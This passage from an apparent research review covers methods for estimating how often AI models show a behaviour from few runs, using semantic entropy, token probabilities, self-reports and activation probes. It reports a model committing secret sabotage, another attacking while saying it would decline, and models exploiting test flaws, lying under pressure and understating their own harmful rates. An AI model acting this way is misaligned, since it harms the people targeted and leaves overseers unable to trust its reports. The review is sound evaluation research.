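Before semantic entropy became common, *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checked biographies by GPT-3 for invented facts by sampling 20 more texts on the same person. In one of its five variants, a model judges whether each new text supports a given sentence of the original, and the sentence's score is the share of texts that do not support it. The method needs only text and shows which sentences are doubtful. However, it takes a lot of computation, since a biography of average length (eight sentences) required 160 judgements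 on top of the 20 extra texts.

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, compare final answers rather than meanings. They run a prompt five times at temperature 0.7, extract the final answer with a fixed rule (the last number, the chosen letter, or whether the output obeys a format) and compute the entropy of the results, which they call answer instability. Across 520 prompt-model pairs, answer instability predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.96 on format instructions but only 0.68 on arithmetic problems and 0.66 on multiple-choice questions.

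They report that it does as well as semantic entropy. That comparison is weak because their version of semantic entropy also grouped answers by exact match, which makes the two measures nearly the same by construction on these tasks. The result supports only the narrower conclusion that a model that compares meanings is unnecessary where a rule can extract the answer. The measure is also coarse, since five runs allow only seven possible values.

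| Method | Samples per question in the study | Token probabilities | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy (Farquhar and colleagues) | 10 | No | Up to 45 pairs to compare, each in both directions |
| Corrected entropy (McCabe and colleagues) | 10 | No | The same grouping, plus entailment scores |
| Evidential entropy (Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues) | 5 | Yes | Grouping that also records one-way entailment |
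| Bayesian entropy (Ciosek and colleagues) | Varies by question | Yes | Grouping, and a small set of other questions for the prior |
| SelfCheckGPT (Manakul and colleagues) | 20, plus the original | No | One judgement per sentence per sample |
| Answer instability (Arana and colleagues) | 5 | No | A rule that extracts the answer |

Comparing the answers usually takes much less compute than generating them. Kuhn and colleagues used a small model for the comparisons, and each new answer needs to be compared with only one member of each existing group. When each run of an agent takes an hour and many tool calls, the total time and compute depend almost entirely on the number of samples.

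### How a noisy yardstick limits apparent accuracy

Sampling error in the yardstick also affects any single-episode estimate that researchers compare with it. Suppose they measure the behaviour rate of many tasks with n runs each. If V is the variance of the true rates p, even a perfect prediction of those rates will have an expected correlation with the measured ones of only about

√( V / (V + E[p(1 − p)] / n) )

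If the true rates are evenly distributed between 0 and 1, the correlation between estimated and measured rates can reach at most 0.58 with one run per task, 0.91 with ten and 0.99 with a hundred. A correlation of 0.5 could therefore come from a very good estimate of the rate if each task was run once, but would mean the estimate is mediocre if each task was run a hundred times.

### Do errors become less consistent on longer tasks?

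Repeated runs can also show whether a model makes the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this to study how AI systems fail. They split the error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the correct one, and variance is the scatter around that average. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its errors are all scatter around the correct behaviour.

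The researchers took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and multiple-choice questions about safety-relevant attitudes. When they sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned, errors were more incoherent on the questions with longer reasoning, for every model and task.

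Longer reasoning might go with more incoherence only because harder questions take longer. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the samples for each question at the median length. The longer half was substantially more incoherent on both science questions and software repairs, though about as accurate. Difficulty cannot explain that difference, because both halves contain the same questions. The result still does not prove that extra reasoning causes incoherence, since a run that starts badly may also go on longer.

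Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose. Averaging several o4-mini answers reduced variance in proportion to the number averaged. Agents can rarely use this method, because actions such as sending an email cannot be averaged.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but inconsistency between runs does not show that a model lacked a goal within a run. On a single pass-or-fail test that a model fails with probability q, the squared bias is q² and the variance is q(1 − q), so error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 1 − q. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs is therefore 99% incoherent, whatever the model does in those runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro committed secret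 sabotage in 11 of 20 runs. The formula attributes 45% of that error to variance, even though the model acted purposefully in each of the 11 runs.

The study also measures bias against a correct answer, which open-ended goals do not have. On the science and general-knowledge questions, the researchers changed the worked examples in the prompt from sample to sample, so part of that variance comes from changes in the input.

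### Low spread is not evidence of safety

Entropy does not depend on which outcome is most common. An agent that declines 90% of phishing requests has an entropy of 0.33, and so does one that carries out 90% of them. An agent that always carries them out has an entropy of 0, the same as one that never does. Mythos 5 likewise had a measured spread of zero in the set of replays where it attacked all 25 times.

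The same problem affects factual questions. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers that a model repeated, in meaning, in all 15 further samples. On science questions, semantic entropy separated a Llama model's other errors from its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.88, but for the repeated errors the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Some of that drop is expected, because the researchers selected these errors for their agreement across samples. The selection does not explain their other finding, that as Qwen and Llama models grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer while the number of repeated errors stayed about level or rose slightly. If that pattern continues, checking for agreement between samples will miss a growing share of the remaining mistakes.

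A different model can catch some of these errors. A large Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model repeated a wrong answer.

Agents show the pattern too. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching for and combining facts. The ten runs on a question followed 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions on average, depending on the model. Answers were correct 82 to 87% of the time on questions with at most two sequences, and 41 to 65% of the time on questions with four or more. Much of this gap reflects how hard the questions were, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the association disappeared once Mehta controlled for difficulty.

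The agents were consistently wrong on 5.5 to 10% of tasks. These tasks accounted for 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors but 25% of Llama 3.1 70B's, so agreement between runs was least informative for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent and accurate of the four models. About 30% of the consistent "errors" on the hardest questions were correct answers that the automatic grader had failed to match. Taking a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that most runs share.

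High spread can also be harmless. A model asked to name a piece by Beethoven can give a different correct answer every time. McCabe and colleagues built a set of 131 such questions, on which high semantic entropy may reflect only the number of good answers.

### Why long agent episodes need a different measure

Semantic entropy works best when each answer makes one claim. Two long transcripts almost never entail each other in full, so ten of them would usually form ten groups and give the maximum entropy of 2.30, even if the agent did essentially the same thing each time. Reducing each transcript to "task completed" would instead give an entropy of 0 for runs that took very different steps.

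Farquhar and colleagues had this problem with biographies a few sentences long. Regenerating a sentence did not work, because the new one might be about the person's family instead of their profession. So they broke each biography into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. This measures how consistently a model states a fact, but an agent's actions can't be tested the same way. Asking an agent whether it would send an email is a different test from seeing whether it sends one, and what Mythos 5 said differed from what it did.

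For agents, the evaluator first has to decide what counts as the same behaviour. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the order in which an agent calls its tools from the arguments it passes to them, and proposes that agents are much more consistent in the order. The arguments may be what matters for safety. Two runs of the phishing agent might call the same tools in the same order, opening the staff directory and then sending one email, but one email could ask every employee for a password and the other could warn the security team.

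Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, measure disagreement over the whole course of an episode. They compare two independent runs from the same starting point, step by step. The distance d between two actions is 0 if they entail each other, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. The measure is the expected total,

U = E[ Σₜ γᵗ d(aₜ, a′ₜ) ]

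where aₜ and a′ₜ are the two runs' actions at step t, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. It has a direct interpretation: the probability that two runs accumulate a disagreement of 1 or more is at most U. If U is 0.2, that happens in no more than 20% of pairs.

Calculating U by resampling takes many full runs, so Abichandani and colleagues trained a small network on pairs of runs to predict U from the text of the episode so far. They then used the prediction as a reward in further training of the agents. The agents' results became more consistent in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, and their progress on the tasks improved in all eight.

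Comparing runs step by step can overstate how much they differ. If one run begins with an extra harmless lookup and then does exactly what the other does, every later pair of actions is misaligned and may count as a disagreement. U also doesn't distinguish good conduct from bad, since an agent that fails in the same way every time scores 0. To learn how often the phishing agent does harm, an evaluator still needs a rule such as "sent at least one message asking for a password", and has to run each resample far enough to see whether the rule applies.

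## What can one response's token probabilities, or the model's own account, reveal?

Token probabilities can show more than a sampled answer because they also cover what the model might have written instead. In one special case, a single reading of them gives the exact behaviour rate.

### When one token decides

If the customer-support agent's entire output is one of its four possible next tokens, the probability of "deny request" is the behaviour rate for denying, which is 1.9% at temperature 1. An evaluator can read it from one forward pass, the computation that turns an input into probabilities for the next token. Estimating the rate from 1,000 runs would instead leave a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. The evaluator has to use the deployed system's temperature and cut-off, and add up the probabilities of any tokens that mean the same thing, such as "Yes" and "yes".

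The same approach works for very short answers. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), a study of consensus in groups of models, needed each model's credence as a two-digit number. The researchers appended each of the ten digits to the prompt and ran the ten versions in one batch. They then multiplied the probability of each first digit by the probability of each second digit after it, which gave the whole distribution over the 100 possible answers without sampling. They rescaled the probabilities to cover only digits, so the result leaves out how often the model writes something other than a number. The mean of the distribution correlated with the number the model actually wrote at 0.90 for a Llama model and 0.87 for a Mistral model.

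### When reasoning comes first

Many models now write some reasoning before they answer or act, and the answer's probability then depends on that reasoning. If x is the input, z a possible reasoning text and y the answer, the behaviour rate is a sum over every possible z:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this sum from the probability of y when the model answers without reasoning. The two can differ greatly, so the probability of a forced immediate answer is not a reliable estimate of the sum.

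Suppose the phishing agent's reasoning can end in three ways:

| Conclusion of the reasoning | Share of runs | Probability of declining afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The request is an attack | 70% | 99.9% |
| The request is an authorised security test | 25% | 2% |
| Undecided | 5% | 50% |

The behaviour rate for declining is 0.7 × 0.999 + 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 72.9%. But one episode shows the evaluator only one row of the table, because the probability at the end of the reasoning is a continuation rate. In most episodes the agent appears almost certain to decline, in a quarter almost certain to comply, and no episode shows a probability near 73%.

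*Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) writes the same sum as an average of the answer's probability over randomly sampled reasoning. The final probability in one episode is therefore an unbiased but very noisy estimate of the behaviour rate. In this example, its variance is 91% of the variance of the outcome alone, so ten episodes with probabilities give about as precise an estimate as 11 without them.

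*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) examines how reasoning affects such probabilities in models that answer questions about images. It tests how well various scores separate correct answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 a random one. The table gives its results for versions of one Qwen model on visual mathematics problems.

| Score | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
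|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The model's accuracy rose from 64% to 70% and 80% while its answers' probabilities became less informative. The pattern varied by task. On expert-level questions, the answer's probability remained moderately useful in the model trained to reason (0.36, down from 0.45). On identifying pet breeds, agreement among samples also became less useful.

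Welch and colleagues attribute the loss to the reasoning text, which usually states the answer before the model formally gives it. The final tokens are then easy to predict, whether the answer is right or wrong. To test this explanation, they masked every mention of the answer in the reasoning of 3,900 responses to general-knowledge questions about images, then recomputed the answer's probability. The probability's score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, nearly the 0.50 it had without reasoning, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Masking the answer helped less clearly on mathematics, where masking random tokens did a lot of damage.

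*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 uncertainty measures on text tasks and found that their effectiveness depends on the task and on whether the model reasons first. Two measures of agreement among samples did best overall. Both studies used correctness as the standard, so neither directly tests estimates of the behaviour rate.

### The probability of a whole response

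Even without reasoning, most responses are longer than one token. The chain rule gives the probability of a response y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Researchers usually work with the negative log-likelihood, −ln p(y | x), which turns the product of token probabilities into a sum and is larger for less probable responses. A response's probability shrinks quickly with length. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 1%. An agent's transcript of 2,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵, even if the agent would do essentially the same thing every time.

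A particular wording can therefore be improbable even when the model is very likely to express that meaning. If the phishing agent always declines but has 1,000 equally likely ways of saying so, each wording has a probability of 0.1% and the behaviour rate is 100%. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2025) gives a real example from Google's Gemma-7B. When asked for the sixth president of the United States, the model assigned a probability of 0.159 to the incorrect answer "John Adams", but only about one in a million to the same name followed by his years in office.

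A response's probability is a lower bound on the rate of any behaviour it shows. The Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy uses the same bound. For example, if one particular refusal has a probability of 0.95, the agent declines at least 95% of the time, but if that refusal has a probability of 0.001, the overall refusal rate could be almost anything.

Some researchers correct for length by averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens. This makes long and short responses easier to compare, but the average is not the response's probability, so it no longer gives even a lower bound on the probability of the behaviour.

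*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that low token probabilities could in principle expose a wrong answer that a model repeats in every sample. Semantic entropy cannot detect such an error because the answer's meaning does not vary between samples.

### Why the most likely response matters

*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024; published at ICLR 2026) proposes an uncertainty measure that requires only one response. It derives the measure from proper scoring rules, which penalise a probabilistic forecast according to what then happens. The expected penalty is lowest when the forecast matches the true probabilities. A model's uncertainty can be measured by treating its own distribution as both the forecast and the truth and calculating the expected penalty, which depends on the scoring rule chosen.

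The logarithmic rule sets the penalty at −ln p(y) when response y occurs. The expected penalty is then

−Σ p(y) ln p(y)

The entropy of a model's responses measures how much they vary across resamples, and semantic entropy applies the same measure to their meanings. Estimating either takes many samples because entropy is a sum that covers every possible response.

The zero-one rule sets the penalty at 0 if the forecast's most likely response y* occurs and at 1 otherwise. The expected penalty is the probability that something else occurs:

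1 − p(y*)

This expression contains only one response. Aichberger and colleagues replace the expression with −ln p(y*), which ranks questions in the same order and is easier to compute when probabilities are very small.

Finding the most likely response, y*, exactly would require searching all possible responses. Greedy decoding approximates it, and G-NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the resulting text. Greedy decoding can miss y*. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and ten equally likely endings follow A but only one follows B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a response with probability 0.06, so G-NLL is 2.81. The most likely response begins with B and has probability 0.4, for a negative log-likelihood of 0.92.

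Such failures seem to be uncommon on short answers. In simulations with a 20-token vocabulary and four-token responses, where the exact answer can be computed, greedy decoding was usually accurate. On trivia questions, a wider search that tracked several candidate responses predicted errors only slightly better. Predictions were considerably worse with an ordinary sampled response than with the greedy one. A recorded episode is normally a sample, so an evaluator who has one still needs access to the model and one extra greedy run to calculate G-NLL.

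Aichberger and colleagues tested how well G-NLL predicted wrong answers compared with semantic entropy and four related measures, each of which was based on ten samples. They used six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, which answered trivia questions, elementary mathematics problems and real Google searches in either a short phrase or a full sentence. G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy, the best alternative, and 0.690 for the version of semantic entropy that uses token probabilities. G-NLL came first in 13 of 18 comparisons, including 10 of the 12 with short phrases. It came first in only three of the six with full sentences, as one would expect if the choice of wording affects the probability of a longer answer.

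That is a good result for a measure that needs a tenth of the samples, but a measure can predict errors well without estimating spread well. For example, two questions might each have a most likely response with a probability of 0.5. G-NLL is then 0.69 for both, but the entropy is 0.69 if the remaining probability all belongs to one other response and 3.80 if it is divided equally among 500. If those 500 responses are all rewordings of the most likely one, the spread over meanings is zero.

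### Adding the next most likely responses

Nguyen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, try to capture more of the distribution by including the K most probable responses. If their probabilities are p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ p_K, the score is

−ln p_K − Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / p_K)

where the sum runs over the K responses. The formula is a lower bound on the entropy of the responses. Its derivation uses the exact probabilities of the top K and assumes that every other response is as probable as the K-th. The others are in fact no more probable than that, so the true entropy can only be higher. With K = 1 the score reduces to the negative log-likelihood of the most likely response. If the top three responses have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the bound is 0.69 with K = 1 and 1.36 with K = 3.

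K counts whole responses, not tokens, so this method needs more than one episode. The researchers generated ten responses per question and kept those above a probability threshold. The method avoids having to compare the responses' meanings, but it still requires generating them.

Across three sets of factual questions and five models, its AUROC for predicting errors averaged 0.739, compared with 0.715 for the single most likely response and 0.618 for semantic entropy. The benefit of extra responses varied greatly. On trivia questions, adding a second response raised the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.80 for a Llama model but slightly lowered it for the smaller Gemma model.

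The comparison favours the new method in two ways. Nguyen and colleagues tuned its threshold on about 100 examples for each pair of model and dataset, and the chosen values ranged from 0.05 to 0.90. They also calculated semantic entropy, which assumes random samples, from responses generated by a search designed to produce varied answers.

One of their examples also shows that the score can be a poor estimate of entropy. For the question about the sixth president, the correct answer "John Quincy Adams" had a probability of 0.455 and appeared three times among the ten responses. The calculation counts it three times and gives 0.40, whereas counting it once gives 1.36. The 0.40 figure is still a valid lower bound, but a much looser one. Counting repeats may help to predict errors, because agreement among the responses then lowers the score, but it also makes the score a mix of two different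 quantities.

### Asking the model how sure it is

An evaluator can also ask the model directly about its answer. Welch and colleagues describe an early version of this from 2022, in which Kadavath and colleagues showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was correct and read the probability of the reply. Because the reply depends on a single token, this gives the exact probability that the model will call the answer correct. That probability may differ from the probability that the answer is correct and from the probability that the model would give the same answer again.

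In tests by Welch and colleagues, such confidence scores held up better than answer probabilities when models reasoned, but they did not always hold up. On the visual mathematics problems, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 when the researchers prompted the Qwen model to reason, but it was 0.29 for the version trained to reason.

Stated confidence seems to work best as a supplement to resampling. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks. Combining stated confidence with agreement between two samples raised the AUROC for predicting errors by up to 12 points on average. The combination outperformed either signal alone, even when the single signal used many more samples.

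### Asking the model to describe its possible answers

A confidence figure concerns only one answer. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) asked in *Self-reflective Uncertainties* whether a model can describe the whole range of answers it might give. For example, a model asked for the main city of France might reply that it is 75% sure of Paris but that Toulouse or Marseille is possible. They developed a metric, SelfReflect, to check whether such a summary is faithful to the answers the model actually gives.

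1. Sample 50 answers to the question from the model.
2. Sample another answer and hide one word in it.
3. Have a second model, the judge, predict the hidden word from the rest of the answer and the summary.
4. Have the judge predict it again, this time with the 50 sampled answers in place of the summary.
5. Measure the distance between the judge's two probability distributions, and average over many hidden words, answers and questions.

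A perfect summary would be as useful to the judge as the samples themselves and would score 0. A summary that mentioned only Paris would make the judge too confident that the hidden word was "Paris", while one that listed the three cities without indicating which was most likely would make the judge too uncertain.

In 94% of cases, the metric gave a good summary a better score than one that left out some possibilities and details. It was less sensitive to the relative frequencies of the answers, which is a weakness for anyone interested in rates. In 74% of cases, it gave a better score to summaries that indicated which answer was most likely than to those that merely listed the options.

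Kirchhof and colleagues tested 20 open models, including four reasoning models, on 3,000 factual questions. Their baseline was the model's greedy answer with no description of alternatives. The table shows scores for three of the models, in thousandths (lower is better).

| Model | Greedy answer | Asked to summarise its possible answers | Shown 20 of its own samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 84 |
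| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 96 | 105 | 90 |

Without samples, the models' descriptions were generally no better than the plain answer, and often worse. Asking the 16 ordinary models to first reason about the possibilities helped only three, by two points each. When the researchers supplied 20 samples to summarise, 19 of the 20 models beat their greedy answers, and the smallest model tied. The gains were 4 to 14 points, and there may be little room for larger ones. On one set of questions, human-written summaries of Qwen2.5 72B's samples scored 90, and the model's own summaries scored 88.

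The models can evidently write a faithful summary when given samples, so without samples they fail because they lack the information. The errors go in both directions. On 36% of questions, Qwen2.5 72B reasoned its way to a list of alternatives although its sampled answers all agreed, so an evaluator who read one of these self-descriptions could see variability that does not exist. The greedy answer mentioned only one option on the 46% of questions where the samples contained several. Supplying samples corrects these errors, but it requires the resampling that the description was supposed to replace.

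### Asking the model to predict its own behaviour

Researchers disagree about whether models have any special knowledge of what they will do. The best-known evidence that they do comes from Binder and colleagues (2024). According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. The survey calls the evidence mixed, citing a later study in which models' judgements about grammar matched their own token probabilities no better than they matched other models'.

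Positive results also have a simpler explanation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models were better at predicting models that resembled them. Every model resembles itself most, so it may predict itself well without examining its own workings. The mechanism may not matter to an evaluator who only wants an accurate estimate.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports encouraging results on a task close to estimating a behaviour rate. The researchers gave models ethical dilemmas with two options and averaged each model's choice probabilities over ten runs with reasoning. They then told the model to predict, without reasoning, what it would eventually choose. GPT-5.2's predictions matched its choices after reasoning much more closely than its immediate answers to the same dilemmas did. Across a wider set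 of tasks, models also predicted themselves better than other models predicted them.

The predictions were better than an immediate answer, but the comparison doesn't show that they were accurate enough to use as rates. The dilemmas also offered two fixed options and involved no tools or changing environment. If the result held generally, a quick question could replace many long runs.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested the idea on behaviours that matter more for safety and got far worse results. They measured how often models showed behaviours such as giving in to a user's incorrect objection, exploiting flaws in a test, lying under pressure or breaking a company's policy. They used nine evaluations and 12 model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Each evaluation had many conditions, such as different school subjects or scenarios, and the models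 predicted their own rate in each. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's forecast for itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's forecast for itself, from its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model's forecast for itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
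| The model's forecast for "capable AI agents in general", from the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' measured rates, without asking the model anything | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Noise in the measured rates does not explain the low correlations, because even with the exact questions, the forecasts typically reached only about a quarter of the correlation that a perfect predictor could have achieved. Frontier models' forecasts from a description were not detectably better than those of smaller models, though the confidence interval does not rule out a modest improvement.

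The forecasts were also biased. When a high rate would be harmful, models put their own rate an average of 15 percentage points below that of a generic agent. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject. The phishing agent's claim that it always declines would therefore be weak evidence. In the UK AISI replays, models carried out attacks in situations where they said an attack would do harm.

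Training models on records of their own behaviour improved some forecasts of that behaviour. It also changed the behaviour, so a trained model's forecasts partly described how it behaved before training. The gains did not extend to other kinds of evaluation.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation that could reconcile their findings with the more positive ones. When a model processes a particular prompt, its internal state may already contain information about the response, which the model may be able to report. But no single forward pass represents a rate across many situations, because that rate exists only as a pattern in the model's behaviour. This explanation is still a conjecture, and it leaves open how well models could forecast their behaviour rate on one fixed input, since most of the conditions in the study combined many different questions.

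An evaluator who has one episode and cannot resample may get a better prior from other models' measured rates on the same task than from the target model's own account. Those rates are useful only where models behave alike. Their correlation with the target model's rates was 0.89 for exploiting flaws in tests, but −0.09 on one of the two evaluations of policy violations by agents.

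## Can a probe on one activation snapshot predict the spread?

A model's activations may carry information about its possible answers even when the model can't describe them, and a probe can look for that information directly. Probes on a single snapshot can predict fairly well which questions will draw varied answers and which problems a model will usually solve. These predictions are useful for ranking inputs, but most are too rough to use as rates. Researchers also have to resample the model on hundreds or thousands of inputs to train the probe.

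### Why a snapshot can contain the answer

A model's weights, input and settings determine its token probabilities, so someone with unlimited computing power who knew how the environment would reply could calculate the phishing agent's refusal rate without resampling. A single activation snapshot contains less information than the weights and input. The model also uses activations from earlier positions as it generates its response, so a snapshot at the last input token may omit information that affects later tokens.

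Even so, experiments on small networks suggest that activations contain much more than the next token's probabilities. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from artificial processes with known hidden states. One of their illustrations is a process that outputs 0, 1 and a random digit in an endless cycle. An observer who joins midway doesn't know the position in the cycle and can only assign a probability to each position. This set of probabilities is called a belief state.

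After seeing "01", the observer knows that the random digit comes next. After "10", two positions are equally likely. In both cases the next digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the digit after that is certainly 0 following "01" and has a 75% chance of being 1 following "10". A network that kept only next-token probabilities would lose this difference.

Shai and colleagues used linear regression to look for belief states in the activations. For a process with three hidden states, the final layer reproduced the fractal pattern that the theory predicts, including on inputs left out of the regression. A second process had 36 belief states, many with identical next-token probabilities. Distances in the network's representation closely matched distances between these belief states (R² = 0.95) but poorly matched distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). This second pattern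 was present in the activations of all layers together but not in the final layer alone, so a probe on one layer can miss information that the network has.

If a model represents belief states linearly, a linear probe can in principle read off the probability of any future event. Let ηₛ be the probability of hidden state s, and vₛ the probability that the behaviour follows from that state. Then

continuation rate = Σₛ ηₛ vₛ

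Finding the values vₛ takes calculation or repeated runs, but the same values then serve for every input. Training a probe similarly takes a lot of work at first and little for each prediction afterwards. However, nobody has a list of hidden states for ordinary text, and these experiments do not show that large models represent rare or distant behaviours so conveniently.

### Why reading it out may cost as much as running the model

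A forward pass has the same number of layers however difficult the problem is. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) therefore compare it to a circuit of limited depth, which can do many things in parallel but only a few in sequence. Writing intermediate tokens and reading them back makes a transformer strictly more powerful. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), the extra power depends closely on the number of these steps.

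Suppose the phishing agent is allowed to send the messages only if a chain of 500 approvals, each referring to the next, ends with the head of security. The agent can follow the chain in its reasoning, one approval at a time. A snapshot taken before the reasoning may not contain the result, and a linear probe adds almost no computation. Predicting what the agent will do could then require following the same chain.

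These results concern the hardest cases, so they don't rule out good predictions on ordinary inputs. A rate can also be easier to predict than a single outcome, as with a fair coin that lands heads about half the time in unpredictable order.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, is trying to establish whether calculation from a network's internals can always at least match sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, published in 2025, states the conjecture for a function with two inputs, a context c and a random x. Here, c could be a request and x the random numbers that select the tokens. If p(c) is the behaviour rate, an estimate from n runs has an expected squared error of p(c)(1 − p(c)) / n. ARC conjectures that for any network there is an explanation, not much longer than the list of weights, from which an algorithm could produce an estimate G(c) in about the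 time of n runs, with

average of (G(c) − p(c))² ≤ average of p(c)(1 − p(c)) / n

where both averages are over contexts.

Knowing the structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a probability. In one of ARC's examples, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find the combined probability, but someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each one's probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total. In another example, the output depends in an effectively random way on ten bits of the input, so there are 1,024 cases to check one by one. With time to check only 512 of them, calculation is barely better than sampling. For this reason, ARC aims only to match sampling in general, though it expects to do much better on trained networks.

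So far the evidence comes from much simpler networks with random weights, studied in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). Their method computes how statistics such as means and covariances change from layer to layer, without running samples. For the same amount of computation, it outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. Trained networks remain an open problem. Wu and colleagues call the general conjecture bold, because it implies that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

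### Semantic entropy probes

Since nobody can yet calculate a language model's behaviour rate from its weights, researchers train probes on examples instead. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, did this for semantic entropy:

1. Give the model a question, generate a greedy answer and save the activation snapshot at a chosen layer and token.
2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1 and compute their discrete semantic entropy.
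3. Repeat for many questions, then divide the entropies into "high" and "low". The threshold is the one that keeps the values in each group closest to the group's average.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts "high" or "low" from the snapshot.

For a new question, the probe takes a single snapshot and returns the probability that the semantic entropy is high. Training it doesn't require correct answers, because semantic entropy depends only on the model's own responses.

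Kossen and colleagues tested five models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of factual questions. For short answers, probes on snapshots from the end of the answer separated high from low entropy with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.95, and later layers generally worked better. When the models answered in full sentences, middle layers were more often the best, perhaps because the last layers mainly handle the wording of the next token.

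Probes on snapshots from the last token of the question scored only slightly lower. This result matters more for estimating variability, because a probe at that position cannot use information from a particular answer.

Some of the probes' accuracy may come from recognising yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers. The researchers suspect this happened with one model on biomedical questions, where even early layers gave very high scores. Another experiment suggests that probes can do more than recognise the type of question. When the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, one Llama model's average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training had included no such passages.

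Splitting entropy into two groups discards detail. An agent that declines nine times out of ten could easily fall into the "low" group with one that always declines. The probe outputs the probability of belonging to a group, which is more detailed than a yes or no but is not an estimate of the entropy.

### Comparison with accuracy probes

Kossen and colleagues also trained probes to predict directly whether an answer was correct. On question types seen in training, the two kinds of probe detected wrong answers about equally well, with average AUROC differences between −2.0 and +2.8 points depending on the model. On question types absent from training, the entropy probes did better for every model, by 2.2 to 10.5 points.

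One possible reason is that an accuracy probe learns which subjects a model is weak in, which helps little on another dataset. Another is that variability is a property of the model itself, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it. Probes predicted semantic entropy more accurately than correctness, which supports the second explanation. Semantic entropy computed from ten samples still detected errors better than either kind of probe. The tests on new question types measured only error detection, so they are indirect evidence about how well predictions of the spread transfer.

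Later research has often used probes to detect invented facts rather than to estimate variability. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), for example, uses semantic entropy as a baseline for its probes. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes for long texts as a step towards practical use, because they need less computation than repeated sampling.

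### Predicting a whole distribution of numbers

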